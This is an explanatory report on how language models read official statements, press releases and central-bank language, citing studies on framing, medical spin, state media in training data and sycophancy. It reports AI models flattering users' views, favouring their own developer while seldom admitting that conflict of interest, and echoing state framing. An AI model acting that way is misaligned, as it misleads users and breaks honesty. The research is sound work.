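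In December 1978, by contrast, analysts checked their files and found that Chinese warnings to Vietnam contained threats that China had not used since its 1962 war with India. Chinese troops entered Vietnam two months later. This is weaker evidence than the 495 warnings, because it rests on a single precedent and the memo recounts it as a success years after the event. Still, either kind of warning would look like a serious threat to someone seeing it for the first time.

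The speaker's authority matters as well. RAND's *The Signal and the Noise* (2021) opens with a tweet by Hu Xijin, then editor of the state-run newspaper *Global Times*. Hu wrote that if Australian troops came to fight in the Taiwan Strait, there was "a high probability" that Chinese missiles would fly towards bases in Australia. An editor at a state newspaper may well know what officials think, but his personal tweet does not commit the government the way a foreign ministry statement would.

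Hu's threat was also conditional, and conditional threats are difficult to score. In an invented example, a government warns its neighbours ten times not to cross a border. They stay back eight times and cross twice, and both times the government attacks. The government used force after only 20 percent of its warnings, but it carried out its threat every time they crossed. A reader who counts the other eight warnings as bluffs will badly underestimate the next one. The 495 "serious warnings" do not have this problem, because each one was a complaint about a flight that China said had already taken place.

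Repetition can weaken a phrase until it conveys almost nothing. Yu argues in *China's Rage Machine* that a "stern warning" issued constantly no longer warns anyone, which fits the record of the 1960s. Yu also argues that the rhetoric now signals a lack of viable options. Repetition alone doesn't support that conclusion, since a government with many options could also repeat a stock phrase out of habit or because dropping it would look like a concession.

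### Hawkish and dovish central banks

Specialists who read central bank statements classify the language as hawkish or dovish. *Interpreting Fedspeak with Confidence* (Yao, Chai and colleagues, 2025) defines hawkish policymakers as those who give more weight to controlling inflation, and dovish ones as those who give more weight to supporting employment. Hawkish language therefore usually points to higher interest rates, or to rates staying high for longer, and dovish language to lower rates.

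Specialists compare each statement with the previous one. Suppose a central bank wrote in March, "Inflation remains high, and further rate increases may be necessary." In May it writes, "Inflation remains high, and the committee will study incoming data." Someone who reads only the May statement sees that the bank is worried about inflation, but comparing the two shows that it dropped the reference to further increases, which is a dovish change. Banks reuse much of their wording from one meeting to the next, so such a change is probably deliberate.

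The meaning of a phrase also depends on the state of the economy. Yao and colleagues give the example of a "strong" labour market. When the economy is overheating, the phrase suggests that the bank may raise rates, but when the economy is weak, it may only mean that no rise is coming soon. A list of hawkish and dovish words cannot capture this difference, so researchers have turned to language models.

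Yao and colleagues tested their system on minutes, press conferences and speeches of the US Federal Reserve from 1996 to 2022. Before the model classifies a passage, a template breaks it into simple relations, such as one thing causing another, and traces how a change would pass through the economy to a policy recommendation. They then trained a model on texts expanded in this way.

The system also estimates how unsure the model is. It takes the model's *K* highest-scoring options and treats each score as an amount of evidence, *α*. It then multiplies two quantities:

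uncertainty = ambiguity × lack of evidence, where lack of evidence = *K* / Σ(*α* + 1)

Ambiguity measures how evenly the evidence is spread over the options (technically, it is an expected entropy). In an invented example, the evidence is 20 for "hawkish" and 1 each for "dovish" and "neutral". The lack of evidence is then 3/25, or 0.12, the ambiguity is 0.33, and the uncertainty is 0.04. If the evidence is 4 for each label, the three figures are 0.20, 1.02 and 0.20, so the uncertainty is about five times as high. When the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the system chooses at random between the two highest-scoring options, weighted by their scores, instead of taking the top one. Yao and colleagues report that the model made more errors where uncertainty was high. For someone asking what a statement means, the measure would be more useful as a warning than as a way of choosing a label.

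The labels were scored with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model applies a label wrongly or misses a sentence that deserves it. Averaged over the three labels, the system reached 0.73, compared with 0.67 for GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model used without extra training. GPT-4.1 was slightly better on press conferences, at 0.68 against 0.67. The correct answers in this test are labels assigned by human readers, so a high score shows only that the model agrees with those readers, who may have misjudged what the Federal Reserve was about to do.

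### Checking the readings against interest rates

Jones (2025), in *Ornithologist*, compared a model's readings with a human reader's and with later interest rates. Jones works at the Reserve Bank of Australia and built the system to read the bank's statements and minutes. The system covers 66 topics, each with a decision tree that Jones wrote by hand. One question, for example, is whether the text describes inflation as a risk, shows policymakers willing to tolerate it, or does not mention it. The software restricts the model to the listed answers. The model can still choose wrongly, but anyone can look up which question it got wrong.

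Jones then drew 100 paragraphs at random and classified them himself. With the labels hawkish, dovish and neutral, the better of two models matched his label on 65 percent of the paragraphs, compared with 38 percent for always picking the most common label. With two more labels, for "leaning" hawkish or dovish, the match rate fell to 58 percent, compared with 31 percent for the most common label. The model's labels were slightly more hawkish than his.

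These figures are hard to generalise for two reasons. Jones both wrote the decision trees and marked the answers, so another economist might have agreed with the model less often. He also used small models that the bank could run on its own computers, and larger models available in late 2026 might do much better.

The comparison with interest rates is more encouraging. Jones averaged the sentence scores for each document and found that they tended to move before the bank's cash rate did. Past scores also helped to predict the rate after allowing for the rate's own past movements, a test known as Granger causality. The scores agreed well with several other measures, including one from JP Morgan. So a system can disagree with its author on a third of paragraphs and still produce a useful average because many of the individual errors cancel out, but this doesn't help a user who pastes in a single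 paragraph.

Another difficulty is that one statement can contain several signals. Santos (2026), in *Reading Copom's Tone*, analysed 80 statements that Copom, the committee that sets Brazil's interest rate, issued between August 2016 and August 2026. A language model classified 1,498 sentences. It marked 33 percent as hawkish, 18 percent as dovish, 42 percent as neutral and the rest as irrelevant to monetary policy. It also gave each hawkish or dovish phrase a weight between 0 and 1. The tone of a statement is

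tone = (*w*ₕ*N*ₕ − *w*ₔ*N*ₔ) / (*N*ₕ + *N*ₔ + *N*ₙ)

where *N*ₕ, *N*ₔ and *N*ₙ are the numbers of hawkish, dovish and neutral sentences, and *w*ₕ and *w*ₔ are the average weights of the hawkish and dovish phrases in that statement. The statement of August 2026 had eight hawkish, two dovish and nine neutral sentences. With the average weights for the whole sample, 0.654 and 0.586, its tone would be (5.23 − 1.17) / 19, or +0.21. With its own weights it was +0.23.

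That is a clearly hawkish tone, but it does not tell a reader that the committee was about to raise the rate. Santos had the model judge separately what each statement indicated about the next decision, on a scale from −1 for an explicit signal of a cut to +1 for an explicit signal of a rise. In August 2026 the direction was unclear, and the model rated uncertainty as higher than at the previous meeting. The averages for longer periods show the same separation:

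| Period | Statements | Average tone | Average guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 to 2020 | 35 | −0.08 | −0.46 |
| 2021 to 2023 | 24 | +0.26 | +0.46 |
| 2024 to August 2026 | 21 | +0.24 | −0.02 |

The committee sounded almost equally worried about inflation in the two later periods, but it usually signaled higher rates only in the first. A reader who treated tone as guidance would have been right in 2022 and often wrong in 2025. Similarly, Harlow could sound optimistic about its future without indicating whether it will cut more jobs.

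Tone and guidance had a correlation of 0.72 over the whole sample. Santos warns against treating this as confirmation, because a language model produced both numbers from the same texts. He has not yet tested the index against later rate decisions. The Brazilian bank Itaú did test iSent, the classifier that inspired the index, and reported a correlation of 0.77 between its scores and the rate change at the following meeting. But central banks tend to raise or cut rates several times in a row, so someone who ignored the text and predicted a repeat of the last decision would often be right too.

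### Simulating disagreement among readers

Specialists sometimes disagree about what a statement means, and predicting how much they will disagree can be useful. In *Interpreting the Interpreter*, Collodel (2026) had a language model play 30 traders with different tolerances for risk, biases such as overconfidence, and styles of analysis. After reading the transcript of a European Central Bank press conference, each trader forecast three interest rates. The more their forecasts differed, the more disagreement Collodel expected in the real market.

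His sample contained 293 press conferences between June 1998 and March 2026, and he ran the simulation ten times for each. He compared the simulated disagreement with the gap between the highest and lowest market rate on the following day. The rank correlation was about 0.5, with a peak of 0.53 for two-year rates, which means that the order of one series accounts for about 28 percent of the variation in the order of the other. The market data begin in 2005, or in 2011 for ten-year rates, so the earliest conferences cannot have contributed to these results.

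A model's training data may include news reports of what happened after an old press conference. Collodel therefore checked conferences from January 2025 onwards separately and found the same relationship. Giving the model data on how much rates had moved around the three previous conferences made its predictions more accurate.

These results are about how much readers will disagree, not which of them is right. If some simulated readers of "no current plans" expect a rise and others expect nothing, an assistant has a reason to present both readings. Even when the readers agree, the assistant has to consider that they may all be making the same mistake, because one model plays them all.

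### Optimistic wording in company announcements

Positive language in a company's press releases can be informative, even though the company gains from sounding optimistic. In *Beyond the Numbers*, Davis, Piger and Sedor (2012) counted the optimistic and pessimistic words in about 23,000 earnings press releases from 1998 to 2003. Companies whose releases were more optimistic on balance tended to earn higher returns on their assets later. Investors also reacted to the wording in the days around the announcement.

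The study controlled for whether earnings had beaten expectations and for other figures published at the same time, so the wording conveyed something that these numbers did not. Davis and colleagues conclude that managers use it to pass on credible information about future performance. This is compatible with the theory of cheap talk, because managers who promise too much will have to explain the shortfall to the same investors when the company reports again in three months.

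An association across thousands of releases is much weaker evidence about any one of them, and plenty of optimistic companies will have disappointed their investors. The finding also applies only loosely to Harlow, because no later result could disprove its phrase about long-term growth. An assistant can report that Harlow gives growth as its aim, without dismissing the phrase as a lie or treating it as a forecast with a track record.

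### Where readings are most reliable

In the more successful readings, the issuer used a fairly stable code, the reader had many earlier texts for comparison, and later events could show whether the reading was right. The two invented statements only partly meet these favourable conditions.

| Text | Stable code | Earlier texts | What would settle the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| German broadcasts | Yes, under central control | Daily output | Captured documents, years later |
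| Chinese warnings | Yes, though phrases wear out | Decades of files | Whether force follows when the other side ignores the warning |
| Central bank statements | Mostly | One after each meeting | The next few rate decisions |
| Earnings releases | Partly | One each quarter | Later returns |
| Harlow Instruments | Partly, since many companies use the same phrases | Mostly other companies' announcements | Job cuts will become known, but the reason for Reyes's exit may not |
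| The ministry | Unknown until the reader finds its earlier statements | Past statements on this and other fees | Whether the fee rises |

Harlow's row suggests that an assistant should be more confident about the job cuts than about Reyes, because readers of earlier announcements usually learned later what "roles will be affected" had meant. If the assistant cannot search for the ministry's earlier statements, it can tell the user that the answer depends on whether the ministry has used the word "current" before.

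Skill at this kind of reading is also hard to pass on. The CIA memo notes that some new analysts never learned it, and that officials often found the evidence unpersuasive even when the conclusion seemed obvious to the analysts. It suggests that this happens because people usually work out the context of a message unconsciously, and so leave it out when they explain their conclusions. The memo proposes setting out the earlier cases on which an inference depends. For the 496th warning, that would mean telling the official about the previous 495.

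A code can also change while people are still relying on it. The American analysts had long treated any departure from the usual Soviet line as a sign of a new policy or a dispute among the leaders. In the late 1980s, under glasnost, the policy of openness, Soviet media began to publish a wider range of opinion, so an unusual article was no longer necessarily a sign of either. The analysts could still use their decades of files, but first they had to work out how editors now chose what to print.

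## When the assistant repeats the issuer's framing

An assistant can mislead a user about the Harlow statement without contradicting a word of it. Suppose it answers:

> Harlow Instruments is realigning its business to focus on long-term growth. The change will affect some roles in its consumer division, and Dana Reyes will move from chief executive to an advisory role.

Every clause in the answer matches something in the press release, but the answer no longer attributes the growth story to Harlow. It also repeats the phrase about affected roles, which may be what the user did not understand. Someone who works in the consumer division could feel reassured after reading it.

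An assistant that repeats the issuer's framing can end up claiming more than the issuer did. If it shortens the ministry's sentence to "The government is not going to raise the fee", it turns a statement about current plans into a promise. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* describes a similar worry about science, that chatbots may omit qualifiers and so make a finding broader than the original.

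### Likely causes

Researchers usually score a summary by how well it matches its source. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) note that existing tests concentrate on factuality, coherence and coverage, and largely ignore framing. The Harlow answer would do well on all three. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) measure framing in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, but they count any change of sentiment between source and summary as a fault. That rule is reasonable for the interviews and customer reviews they studied, but it would give a perfect score to a press release summary that kept the company's upbeat tone.

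The source also supplies the vocabulary. An assistant that replaces "roles will be affected" with "job cuts" has to draw on outside knowledge and risks being wrong, whereas nobody can fault it for reusing the company's phrase. The order of the text may matter too. Alessa and colleagues found that summaries resembled the first third of a source more closely than the middle or the end, and a press release usually opens with the issuer's preferred account.

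Training data may be another cause. Companies publish many free press releases, and news sites reprint them, so the phrase "strategic realignment" probably appears in the data in many announcements but few explanations of what it means. The size of this effect is uncertain, and the best measurements of a comparable effect concern state media.

### Spin in medical abstracts

Medical trials are a good test of whether an assistant repeats the issuer's framing, because a reader can check a report's language against its statistics. In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used 30 abstracts of cancer trials that overstated the treatment's value, although none of the trials had found a statistically significant benefit on its main outcome. Boutron and colleagues had written a second version of each abstract, without the spin, for an experiment on human readers published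 in 2014. They kept it within 25 words of the original's length and replaced the treatments' names with labels such as "treatment A".

One pair of abstracts describes a breast cancer trial. The disease took a median of 5.4 months to progress on treatment A and 3.4 months on the alternative, a difference that chance could easily explain (*P* = 0.43). The original abstract concludes that treatment A was "at least as effective" and that the results slightly favoured it, while the rewritten one concludes that it was not more effective.

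Yun and colleagues first asked 22 models whether each abstract contained spin. The models were right 67 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 97 percent, followed by GPT-4o Mini at 85 percent. Some of the weakest models gave the same answer for every abstract.

In separate prompts, the models rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. Their ratings averaged 3.38 points higher after reading the spun version than after reading the neutral one. The difference was 0.71 points among the clinicians and researchers in the 2014 experiment. Every model's rating moved more than the experts' did. This was true even of the six models that had detected spin with more than 80 percent accuracy, so a model could recognise spin when asked about it and still be swayed by it when rating the treatment.

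The two versions differ in content as well as tone, so some of the 3.38-point difference may be justified. For example, the neutral breast cancer abstract adds figures on deaths and treatment failure that might lead a careful reader to lower the rating. But the experts' ratings, based on the same pairs of abstracts, differed much less between versions.

Yun and colleagues also asked the models to explain each abstract in language a fifth-grader could understand, the task closest to explaining a press release. Three models then rated the treatments from these summaries alone. They rated treatments higher when the summarized abstract was spun, by 2.47 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.59 for GPT-4o Mini and 4.32 for OpenBioLLM 70B, so the spin had carried over into the summaries. Because models did the rating, these figures do not show how far a patient would be misled. Yun and colleagues also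 could not tell whether the summaries had made the spin stronger.

### What the prompts achieved

Yun and colleagues tried three prompts to reduce the effect. In the first, they told the model whether the abstract actually contained spin. In the second, they gave it its own earlier judgement of whether the abstract contained spin. In the third, they asked it to check for spin and rate the treatment in a single answer. All three included an explanation of spin and advice to be more sceptical of abstracts that contain it.

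They then repeated the experiments on 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, for which GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions. The table gives the average difference in benefit ratings between spun and neutral versions.

| Prompt | 30 cancer pairs | 150 further pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Rating only | 3.38 | 1.99 |
| With the model's own earlier verdict on spin | 2.59 | 2.00 |
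| With the correct verdict | 1.94 | 1.05 |
| Look for spin, then rate | 1.14 | Between 1.05 and 1.99 |
| Human experts, rating only | 0.71 | Not tested |

Looking for spin first worked best on the cancer abstracts, but even there the models were still more easily swayed than the experts. On the larger set, giving a model its own earlier verdict did not help. The models detected spin in that set only 60 percent of the time, so many of those verdicts were wrong.

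A smaller difference also doesn't prove that the ratings are better. A model that gave every treatment a 2 would show no difference and would be useless. GPT-4o Mini's ratings for one trial of a cervical screening method are more reassuring. It gave the spun abstract a 7 and the neutral one a 3 when asked only for a rating, but a 4 and a 2 when it looked for spin first. Most of the change came from the lower rating for the spun abstract, which is what the prompt was meant to achieve.

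An assistant could do something similar with Harlow by identifying the company's favourable wording before explaining the statement. Yun and colleagues did not test this on corporate or government texts, which often have no table of results to check the wording against.

### Evidence from newer models

All 22 models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may be less influenced by spin. Most of the later medical studies do not settle this, because they test whether models can classify trials, not whether spin changes how models judge a treatment.

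Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, asked three OpenAI models whether 250 cancer trials had met their main goal. The best model, o1, was right 92 percent of the time when given only the abstract's conclusions and 97 percent when given the title and full abstract. It misclassified ten failed trials as successes until it was given the full abstract. In six of the ten, the conclusions did not mention the main outcome. In two others, they clearly named the better treatment but did not identify it as the control.

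*Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) tested how well small open models could check whether a trial reported the outcome it had set out to measure, which is one part of spin detection. Three models voting together reached an F1 score of 0.78, below the 0.87 to 0.90 that an earlier team reported for older models trained specifically for the task.

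More recent models follow a text closely even when it is wrong. In *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, Windisch et al. (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 trial abstracts altered to contradict the real results. The models' answers matched the altered text 96 to 99 percent of the time. This is correct when a model is asked to report what an abstract states, but a model that treats a press release the same way will pass on the company's claims.

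*Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (Zhou and Zhang, November 2026) comes closer to testing whether framing sways a model. Zhou and Zhang wrote five Chinese news headlines for each of 60 events, half real and half invented, and four Chinese models rated each event's severity on a five-point scale. Compared with an objective headline, one with emotional wording and an approximate number raised the rating by 0.65 to 0.88 points, and a positive headline lowered it by 0.34 to 0.52.

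Zhou and Zhang also used 29 pairs of published headlines, one objective and one manipulative. All four models rated the manipulative headlines as more misleading on average, but they also rated the events those headlines described as more severe, by 0.19 to 0.54 points. This resembles the result for medical spin, since the models detected the slant but were still influenced by it.

Supplying the article body reduced the effect on severity by 54 to 80 percent, depending on the model. The study reports no confidence intervals for these differences, and its 20 human raters were too few to show whether people resist slanted headlines better than models do. Still, the result is another reason to read a company's regulatory filing alongside its press release.

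### Summaries that change the framing

Models sometimes change the framing they are given. Pastorino and Moosavi studied 15,499 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, written by 27 systems including GPT-4 and early Claude and Llama models. For one article, the human-written summary reported that a study had found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in South African burgers and sausages, while a model's summary described the country as "hit by a growing scandal".

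Three GPT models voted on whether each summary contained framing, and Pastorino and Moosavi used expert labels for 320 summaries to correct the resulting rates. Experts found framing in 78 percent of the summaries that the models marked as framed and in 16 percent of the rest. If the models marked 60 of 100 hypothetical summaries as framed, the corrected estimate would be 0.78 × 60 + 0.16 × 40, or about 53.

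By this measure, about 53 percent of human-written summaries of political news contained framing, and nearly all the more capable models exceeded that rate. For health and science, the human rate was 31 percent, and many of the larger models exceeded that too. Because these comparisons are with human summaries, not the articles, they don't show whether a model copied its framing or invented it.

Alessa and colleagues had four older models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 electronics reviews, then used another model to label each source and summary as positive, negative or neutral. The summary's label differed from the source's in 21.86 percent of cases. Some of these differences are probably labelling errors.

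In the reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. Three of the models made this change in 6 to 7 percent of their summaries, and Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, made it in 21 percent. In the interviews, the most common change was from negative to neutral, but the models also changed 7 to 9 percent of the texts from neutral to negative.

These results are evidence against the idea that models always amplify praise. But a toned-down summary can still repeat the issuer's framing. The Harlow answer at the start of this section is calm, yet it presents the company's stated purpose as fact.

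### State media in training data

Governments can influence an assistant's explanations through the news in its training data, before a user pastes in anything. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, for text from media that the Chinese state scripts or coordinates. They found matches in 1.64 percent of documents, about 41 times the figure for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 percent.

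To test whether such text affects a model's answers, Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2, an open model, additional training on it. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80 percent of comparisons. They also asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English, and human raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 75.3 percent of the time. When the team later repeated the audit on current models, all of them showed the same pattern.

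Across 37 countries, models gave more pro-government answers in the main local language where the press was less free. This result is only a correlation, and states can also influence models by means other than training data. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* points out that Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content. That may help explain why DeepSeek's model, when asked about the Chinese government's past failings in public health, replied that it was important "to focus on the positive achievements" (reported in *DeepSeek for healthcare*). But regulation cannot explain the change in Llama 2, because only its training text was different.

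The share of state media in training data varies widely by language. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that it makes up 0.2 to 0.6 percent of pages in a large English web collection used for training, but 7.8 percent in Belarusian and 17.8 percent in Uyghur. These totals include independent public broadcasters. In English, outlets under government editorial control supplied 39 percent of state-media pages in 2013 and 93 percent in 2025 (both figures use 2025 classifications). The latest rise happened mostly because independent outlets blocked the software that collects web pages.

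Some developers filter their data in response. *TildeOpen LLM (2026)* describes a model whose developers screened out Russian state propaganda, reasoning that Russian law suppresses opposing views and so leaves the state's position over-represented online.

Filtering training data does not help if an assistant then searches the web and finds the issuer's own outlets. Li and colleagues had four older models answer questions about territorial disputes using state media articles. The models agreed with Wikipedia, the reference for correct answers, less often than they did without the articles in 8 of 16 settings, and more often in only 2. Using media from every country involved made the answers more consistent across languages but no more accurate. An assistant checking the ministry's statement would therefore do better to look for budget documents or past fee changes than for more government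 news.

### Statements by the assistant's own developer

AI companies issue press releases too, and users may ask a company's own model to explain them. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models respond more favourably to bad news about their makers. They asked 21 models from seven companies about 206 negative news stories involving those companies, in 25 different ways. Other models scored how favourable each answer was. The analysis accounted for some stories being worse than others and some models being milder about every company.

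On the resulting scale, 1 would mean a company's models were entirely favourable about their maker and entirely unfavourable about the other companies. The scores were 0.15 for xAI, 0.08 for DeepSeek, 0.05 for Anthropic and 0.04 for OpenAI. Finke and Casper found no such bias in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. Among models from each of the four companies with a bias, the newest one tested was the least biased, which could reflect real improvement or a better ability to recognise a test.

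Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, found a similar bias in forecasts. They asked models how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst, in prompts where the user mentioned possibly investing in a particular AI company. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, their developer, than when it was OpenAI. These models often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely admitted that it had affected the estimate. GPT models showed no bias towards OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. Betley and colleagues developed their tests mainly on Claude models and warn against using the tests to rank developers.

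The cause is unclear. Finke and Casper suggest that developers may have trained the bias in, deliberately or by accident, or that the models may have developed it themselves. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that when models were given a false identity, their preferences followed that identity instead of the true one. A model might therefore favour its developer partly because its instructions name the company.

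Neither Finke and Casper nor Betley and colleagues tested explanations of a developer's statements, where the company's wording could add to any existing bias. A more direct test would be to change only the issuer's name in a statement. A user who wants to understand an Anthropic press release can also ask a model from another company.

### Is repeating the source neutral?

Someone might defend the Harlow answer as neutral. The assistant has no inside knowledge of the company, and any inference it adds might be wrong or unfair. On this view, it should report what Harlow wrote and let the user judge.

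Assistants have good reason to attribute an issuer's framing to the issuer. An assistant can write "Harlow says it is focusing on long-term growth" without taking a side, and can do the same for any issuer, but if it drops "Harlow says", it takes Harlow's side. The problem is obvious when two issuers disagree. Li and colleagues quote Russian state media reporting that Crimea "rejoined Russia" and Ukrainian state media reporting that Russia annexed it. An assistant that repeated each source as fact would contradict itself depending on which article the user pasted in.

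Attributing a statement to its issuer does not tell the user what the statement omits. A user who asks what Harlow's statement really means has already read the company's version. If the assistant leaves out the probable job cuts to avoid seeming critical, the user is left with the impression Harlow chose its wording to give.

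## When the assistant adds cynicism the text does not support

An assistant that is determined not to be fooled by an issuer can make the opposite mistake. Asked what the ministry's sentence really means, it might reply:

> The government has already decided to raise the fee. "No current plans" is how ministers buy time before they announce it.

The sentence does not rule out a rise, and an informed reader would point that out. But a government that has decided to raise the fee has a plan to raise it, so the assistant is accusing the ministry of lying, and its only evidence is the ministry's choice of words. A user could easily miss how much the assistant has added, because "a rise is possible" and "they have decided" both suggest a higher fee.

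For Harlow, the assistant might write:

> "Transition to an advisory role" is corporate code for being fired. The board is blaming Reyes for the consumer division's losses.

Companies use this neutral wording for both friendly and hostile departures, and Harlow has not reported any losses. The assistant started with a suspicion about Reyes and then made up a fact to explain it.

A single verb can also add cynicism to an answer that otherwise looks neutral. "The ministry refused to rule out a rise" implies somebody asked it to, and "Harlow admitted that roles will be affected" implies the company had been hiding this.

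### Misreading everyday questions

The most direct measurements of this kind of error come from ordinary conversation. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) tested whether language models can tell what a speaker implies by asking a question. When a stern father asks his daughter, who is playing a video game, "Have you done your homework?", he is telling her to stop playing and do it. When a panicked student asks classmates the same question, the student is letting them know that he or she hasn't finished. Arai and Ren kept each question fixed and changed only the setting, so a model could not find the answer from the wording alone.

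Arai and Ren chose 30 questions by hand, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, expanded these to 300. GPT-4o also wrote the settings and the comment each setting was meant to imply. A test item has a question, a setting and five possible comments, each of which would be a reasonable reading in some setting. Arai and Ren showed the items to 62 people recruited online and kept the 819 items on which at least four out of five annotators chose the same comment.

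Twelve models then answered a harder subset of 400 items. Their scores ranged from 45 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 67 percent for o3, while people averaged about 88 percent and guessing would give 20 percent. Requiring the models to write an explanation before answering changed their scores by −3 to +6 points.

The gap probably overstates how often models misread ordinary questions. Arai and Ren chose the hard items partly because people had disagreed with a model about them or with the meaning GPT-4o had intended. The selection also raised the human average. If the same annotators supplied that average, it could not have fallen below 80 percent, because at least four in five of them had to agree on an item before it entered the test.

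In one test item, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People understood this as an offer of help. A model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself", apparently because it interpreted the confident manner as condescension. Arai and Ren call this error malintent attribution. They found that people were reluctant to assume hostility without an explicit sign of it, while models often based their interpretation on one negative detail.

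Arai and Ren call another recurring error over-fixation on detail. In one example, a parent who earlier ignored a child's request for louder music asks, with a sheepish expression, whether the child could turn the volume down. People interpreted this as a request to lower the volume, but a model interpreted it as an apology for not having considered the child's love of music. The word "sheepish" is compatible with that reading, but also with mild embarrassment about making the request. They do not report how often either error occurred.

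An assistant also reads too much into a detail if it treats the word "current" as proof of a decision, or Reyes's advisory role as proof of a dismissal. Hedging is a common cause of such mistakes. In EvasionBench, a test of evasive answers, hedging can make a direct answer look evasive.

When models write, they also give remarks more specific implied meanings than the words support. Arai and Ren asked people and GPT-4o to invent a setting in which "Are we having dinner at home tonight?" is an insult. One person imagined a husband asking it after his wife's home-cooked meal had gone wrong, which implies that the cooking was poor. In GPT-4o's scene, an adult child asked it to mock a parent's messy dining area, which was supposed to imply that the parent could not manage the house. Overall, raters judged that a listener would be more likely to infer the intended comment when a person had written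 the scene.

DRInQ does not test official statements. Its speakers are fictional, so the correct answer is whatever most annotators inferred. Most of the speakers are relatives, friends or colleagues, for whom goodwill is a sensible default. A reader has less reason to assume goodwill from a company announcing job cuts, but drawing a large conclusion from one detail is a mistake whoever the speaker is.

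Arai and Ren also note that in other tests, models tend to read figurative and indirect language too literally. A general instruction to read more into a text, or less, would therefore correct some answers and make others worse.

### Prompts for charity and caution

Arai and Ren tried to reduce the errors with four prompts. The charitable prompt told the model to be generous about the speaker's intent and not to assume malice that the setting did not support. The conservative prompt told it to infer nothing from a detail unless it was clearly relevant to why the speaker had asked the question. The reasoning prompt told it to interpret the question by itself, then consider how the setting changed the meaning, and then choose. The fourth prompt combined the other three.

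Arai and Ren ran these prompts on six OpenAI models. Small models improved considerably on the full set of items, with GPT-5 Nano rising from 41 to 73 percent and GPT-5 Mini from 71 to 81 percent, close to GPT-4o's 82 percent. The reasoning prompt helped most, and the charitable and conservative prompts produced similar, smaller gains. Larger models barely changed, and no model reached the human average. GPT-5 Nano's starting score is puzzling because it scored higher, 45 percent, on the harder subset, so part of its improvement may come from differences in how the two tests were set up.

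For official statements, the conservative prompt seems the better one to copy. It has the assistant check whether a detail supports a conclusion, and that check applies equally to flattering and unflattering conclusions. The charitable prompt could lead an assistant to explain that Harlow values Reyes's advice and wants to keep her close, which would be echoed framing. Nobody knows how either prompt would affect explanations of press releases, since Arai and Ren tested only conversation.

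### The pull of the question

The user's question can also push an assistant towards cynicism. "What does this really mean?" implies that the real meaning differs from the stated one, so an assistant that answers "It means roughly what it says" may seem to have failed, even when that answer is right.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answer towards what the user appears to believe. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, measured it on about 42,000 factual questions. They asked 14 openly available models each question on its own, with a correct opinion from the user, and with an incorrect one. Every model was most accurate when the user's opinion was correct and least accurate when it was incorrect.

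The wording of the opinion made a large difference. When users wrote "We think the answer is X" and asked "What do we think the answer is?", an incorrect opinion lowered accuracy by 29 points, to 28 percent. Attributing the same mistake to an unnamed expert lowered it by 16 points. Users who said they were not very sure had the least influence. A user's claim to be an expert hardly mattered, and neither did a warning that the user would evaluate the response. Larger models adopted fewer incorrect opinions, but they were no better at recovering from their own errors.

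Those questions have answers that anyone can look up. The meaning of a press release is less certain, and Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, studied questions closer to it in that respect. They used moral disputes from Reddit, pairs of answers to compare, and contested questions such as whether video games make children smarter. To each they added a remark leaning towards one answer or away from it. Their score is

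*S* = log₁₀(*P*₊ / *P*₋)

where *P*₊ is how often the model gives that answer when the user leans towards it, and *P*₋ is how often it does so when the user leans away. (A tiny constant added to both prevents division by zero.) In an invented example, a model predicts a fee rise for 60 of 100 users who expect one and for 30 of 100 users who don't. Its score is log₁₀ 2, or 0.30. A model that ignored the users' leanings would score zero.

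On the moral disputes, the average scores ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3, which corresponds to agreeing about 1.3 and 3.3 times as often. More confident remarks usually had more effect. Remarks phrased as commands had the most effect, while those phrased as questions often had little. On the contested questions, Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, scored 0.86 after confident commands and 0.23 after confident questions. The models had to answer with a single token, roughly one word, so they could not reason first.

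"What does this really mean?" is a question and does not name a particular hidden meaning, so it probably sways an assistant less than "We both know they've already decided, so explain how they're hiding it." Neither study asked models to explain a text, so this is an inference from simpler tasks.

Bhalla and Gligorić found that telling models not to be sycophantic reduced the effect in some and increased it in others, including Llama 4 Scout. Showing the models ten examples was more effective. In each example, the answerer identifies what the user assumes, considers the answer under the opposite assumption, and then sets the user's assumption aside before deciding. With the most confident remarks, the examples cut Llama's score from 0.56 to 0.06 and Claude Opus 4.6's from 1.40 to 0.02. But they pushed Claude Haiku 4.5, which already tended to lean against the user, further in that direction,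 to −0.37.

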